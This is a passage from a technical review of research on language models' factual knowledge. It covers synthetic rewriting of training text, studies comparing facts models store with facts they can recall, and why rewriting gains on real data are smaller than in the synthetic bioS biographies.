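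Training on synthetic questions could also lead to wrong answers. When asked in Russian how long crows incubate their eggs, a model trained on question-answer pairs generated by a search system gave the number of eggs. The training data contained an ambiguous, similarly worded question with that answer. The model had apparently learned to respond to the wording of the question, the kind of shortcut the bioS design was meant to exclude.

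### More text for each fact

Much larger gains are possible when developers generate a lot of text about a few documents. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model propose ways of studying each document, such as arranging events on a timeline, linking new facts to familiar ones or testing itself, and then write new text using each method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on this text and tested it on 3,449 SimpleQA questions with answers in Wikipedia and on questions about companies' financial filings.

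| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Financial questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Varied study methods | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

(The financial scores are for questions that mainly require finding information, not calculating with it.)

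Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, so Llama had very likely been trained on these articles several times before the experiment. It still answered only 7.4% of the questions. After training on the varied study texts, it did almost as well from memory as it had with the article in the prompt.

As Lin and colleagues generated more paraphrases, the benefit soon levelled off, probably because there are only so many ways to reword an article. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) had found the same with Llama 3 8B. Its method is to list the people, places and ideas in a document and write new text about how they are related. Training on 455 million tokens of this text raised accuracy on questions about the documents from 39.5% to 56.2%. Accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of the amount of text, but rose much more slowly with plain rephrasing. Both results agree with Lee and colleagues'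 finding that explanations can help where paraphrases do not.

These studies lack the split between training and test questions that makes bioS scores easy to interpret. A program that writes thousands of questions about an article will probably write some that resemble the test questions, and the model can then answer those test questions without extracting anything from the article. This could partly explain why generated questions work better than paraphrases on the Wikipedia test. The study texts may contain such questions too, since self-testing was one of the methods. Developers could easily add the bioS split by generating questions for only half of the articles and testing the model on the other half.

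These gains also came from a very large amount of text. Lin and colleagues generated about 4 billion words for each method. The test used only about 0.1% of Wikipedia's 6 million articles, so they generated more than half a million words per article.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Tencent (2026), in *AFCS*, tried to cover nearly all of Wikipedia with far less text. They extracted 313 million separate facts from 6.7 million articles and had a model write about individual facts instead of rewriting whole passages. They then trained Olmo 3 7B on 20 billion tokens of this text, about 64 for every extracted fact.

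Accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 3.6% to 5.6%, while two methods that rewrite passages each reached 4.0%. Accuracy on PopQA, which has easier questions, rose more, from 23.1% to 29.8%, while the passage methods reached 25.7% and 26.4%. In a model with 32 billion parameters, PopQA accuracy rose from 29.2% to 37.2%.

Omissions explain some of the difference between the methods. In articles with at least 100 facts, the two passage-rewriting methods preserved 61% and 67% of the facts, while writing from individual facts preserved 83%. The rewriting models tended to skip table rows, minor names and exact dates. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem in bioR by checking every biography. Without such a check, rewriting real documents will make prominent facts easier to learn but leave obscure ones, where repetition would help most, as rare as before.

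Lin and colleagues tested cases between these two extremes. When they added texts covering 4 or 16 times as many Wikipedia articles, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. A higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary web text restored it, even though the original articles then made up only 2.5% of the training text. This result is probably consistent with a frequency threshold, because 2.5% divided among about 6,000 articles still gives each article one token in every 240,000, which may be well above the threshold for a model with 8 billion parameters.

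### Facts that models store but do not recall

Outsiders can't see the training text of commercial models, so they have to infer from the models' behavior which facts the models have stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, did this for 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To decide whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, typically about 100 words. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question that replaced the last sentence. They ran each version eight times, without letting the model reason first, and counted the fact as stored if most of the gradable responses to either version were correct. This is close to the test for a memorized attribute in bioS.

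The test for whether the model knew a fact was harder and was given without the article. The model had to answer four questions about the fact correctly most of the time. Two questions followed the article's wording order, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they could not recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but the larger models could not recall many of the additional facts they stored.

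Part of the gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as stored if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The results for each direction are more informative. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when the question reversed it. So even in the easier direction, it failed to recall about a sixth of them.

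Given the opening of an article, a model might also infer an answer it hasn't stored. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model's 85% failure rate suggests that the answer can rarely be inferred from the text alone. But a larger model can infer more from the same 100 words, so the figure of 95% to 98% may be somewhat too high.

The gap between storing and recalling facts was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the articles and 94.5% from the least-viewed fifth. Among the stored facts, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones and only 63.3% of the rare ones. The bioS results would suggest this pattern if little-viewed subjects appear in fewer differently worded documents. However, these subjects also appear less often, and page views can't separate the two effects.

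In contrast, the wording of a question had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons. Commercial models were trained on far more questions than the small models that failed on lists of capitals, so this result is consistent with the experiments on request forms.

Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored but could not recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. It helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular ones by 11. Even with reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall 11% to 12% of the facts.

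The questions in this test take only one step to answer, so Calderon and colleagues argue that reasoning mainly helps a model retrieve facts rather than deduce them. The biography experiments suggest that if a model has tied a fact to the text around it, writing down related facts first would help by restoring some of that text. A test would be whether successful reasoning mentions other facts from the same article more often than unsuccessful reasoning does.

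A model may also recognize an answer that it cannot produce. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. *The Future of Facts* tracked both abilities while fine-tuning eight open models on 150 invented facts, each in ten wordings. It repeatedly tested whether the models could give the answer and whether they could accept a true statement and reject a false one. In every model family, the models learned to recognize the facts before they could produce the answers. When the models then trained on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and leveled off.

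The researchers found a similar gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 for real stock prices and basketball results. For games played around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct final score half the time, but it accepted the correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. For winning lottery numbers, which few pages mention, the models never became reliable at both tasks.

Recognition is weaker evidence of storage than completing the original text. A model that has stored only who won a game can still reject some false scores. Such partial memory may also explain why more reasoning did not noticeably help the models give the scores and prices, a result that seems to contradict Calderon and colleagues. Related facts can lead a model to the name of a concert venue, but few of them help with the exact closing price of a stock index. The two studies also made different comparisons. Calderon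 and colleagues switched reasoning on and off, while *The Future of Facts* mostly compared amounts of it, so most of the benefit may come from the first small amount of reasoning.

Fine-tuning for a specialist field can widen the gap. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), this fine-tuning lowered a model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, from 65.0% to 44.0%, while scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed level or rose slightly. The three tests ask about different facts, so the comparison doesn't show that any particular fact survived, but it fits the earlier experiments in which seemingly forgotten facts came back.

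### Why rewriting helps less than in bioS

Varied text raised accuracy by 87 percentage points in bioS, but by only 5 in Moonshot's test and 7 in Yandex's. Several differences between the invented and real data could explain the smaller gains.

The web already restates many facts. The founding date of Saint Petersburg appears in encyclopedias, travel guides and school essays, so even unrewritten web training text presents it in many wordings and orders. Only facts confined to one or two documents resemble those in the synthetic datasets with a single biography per person.

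Real facts are also related to one another, so a model that has not stored a film's country of origin may infer it from the director's name. In bioS, only the employer helps a model infer another attribute. A model can therefore answer some questions about real documents it has learned poorly, which leaves less room for rewriting those documents to improve its answers.

The number of times each fact appears differs even more. Every fact in bioS appeared about 540 times, so the models memorized all of them, and a wrong answer almost always meant a failure of extraction. Kimi K2 was trained on the test documents for ten passes, and many of its wrong answers may concern facts it never stored, as Smith and colleagues' results for little-studied topics suggest. Rewriting might then help by making facts easier to memorize, or fail because each fact is still too rare. Neither Moonshot nor Yandex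 reports whether its model could complete the original documents, so their results can't separate memorization from extraction. Calderon and colleagues' test, which uses the opening of the article, could separate the two without access to the model's parameters.

Web text also contains many questions with answers. A model trained on it gets something like mixed training from the start, and in bioS, mixed training alone gave 86.6% accuracy with one fixed biography per person. Questions make up a much smaller share of web text than of that experiment's training data, and they are seldom about the same facts as the surrounding documents. Even so, Jiang and colleagues roughly doubled Llama 2's accuracy on bioS by training it earlier on questions about other subjects, without changing the biographies.
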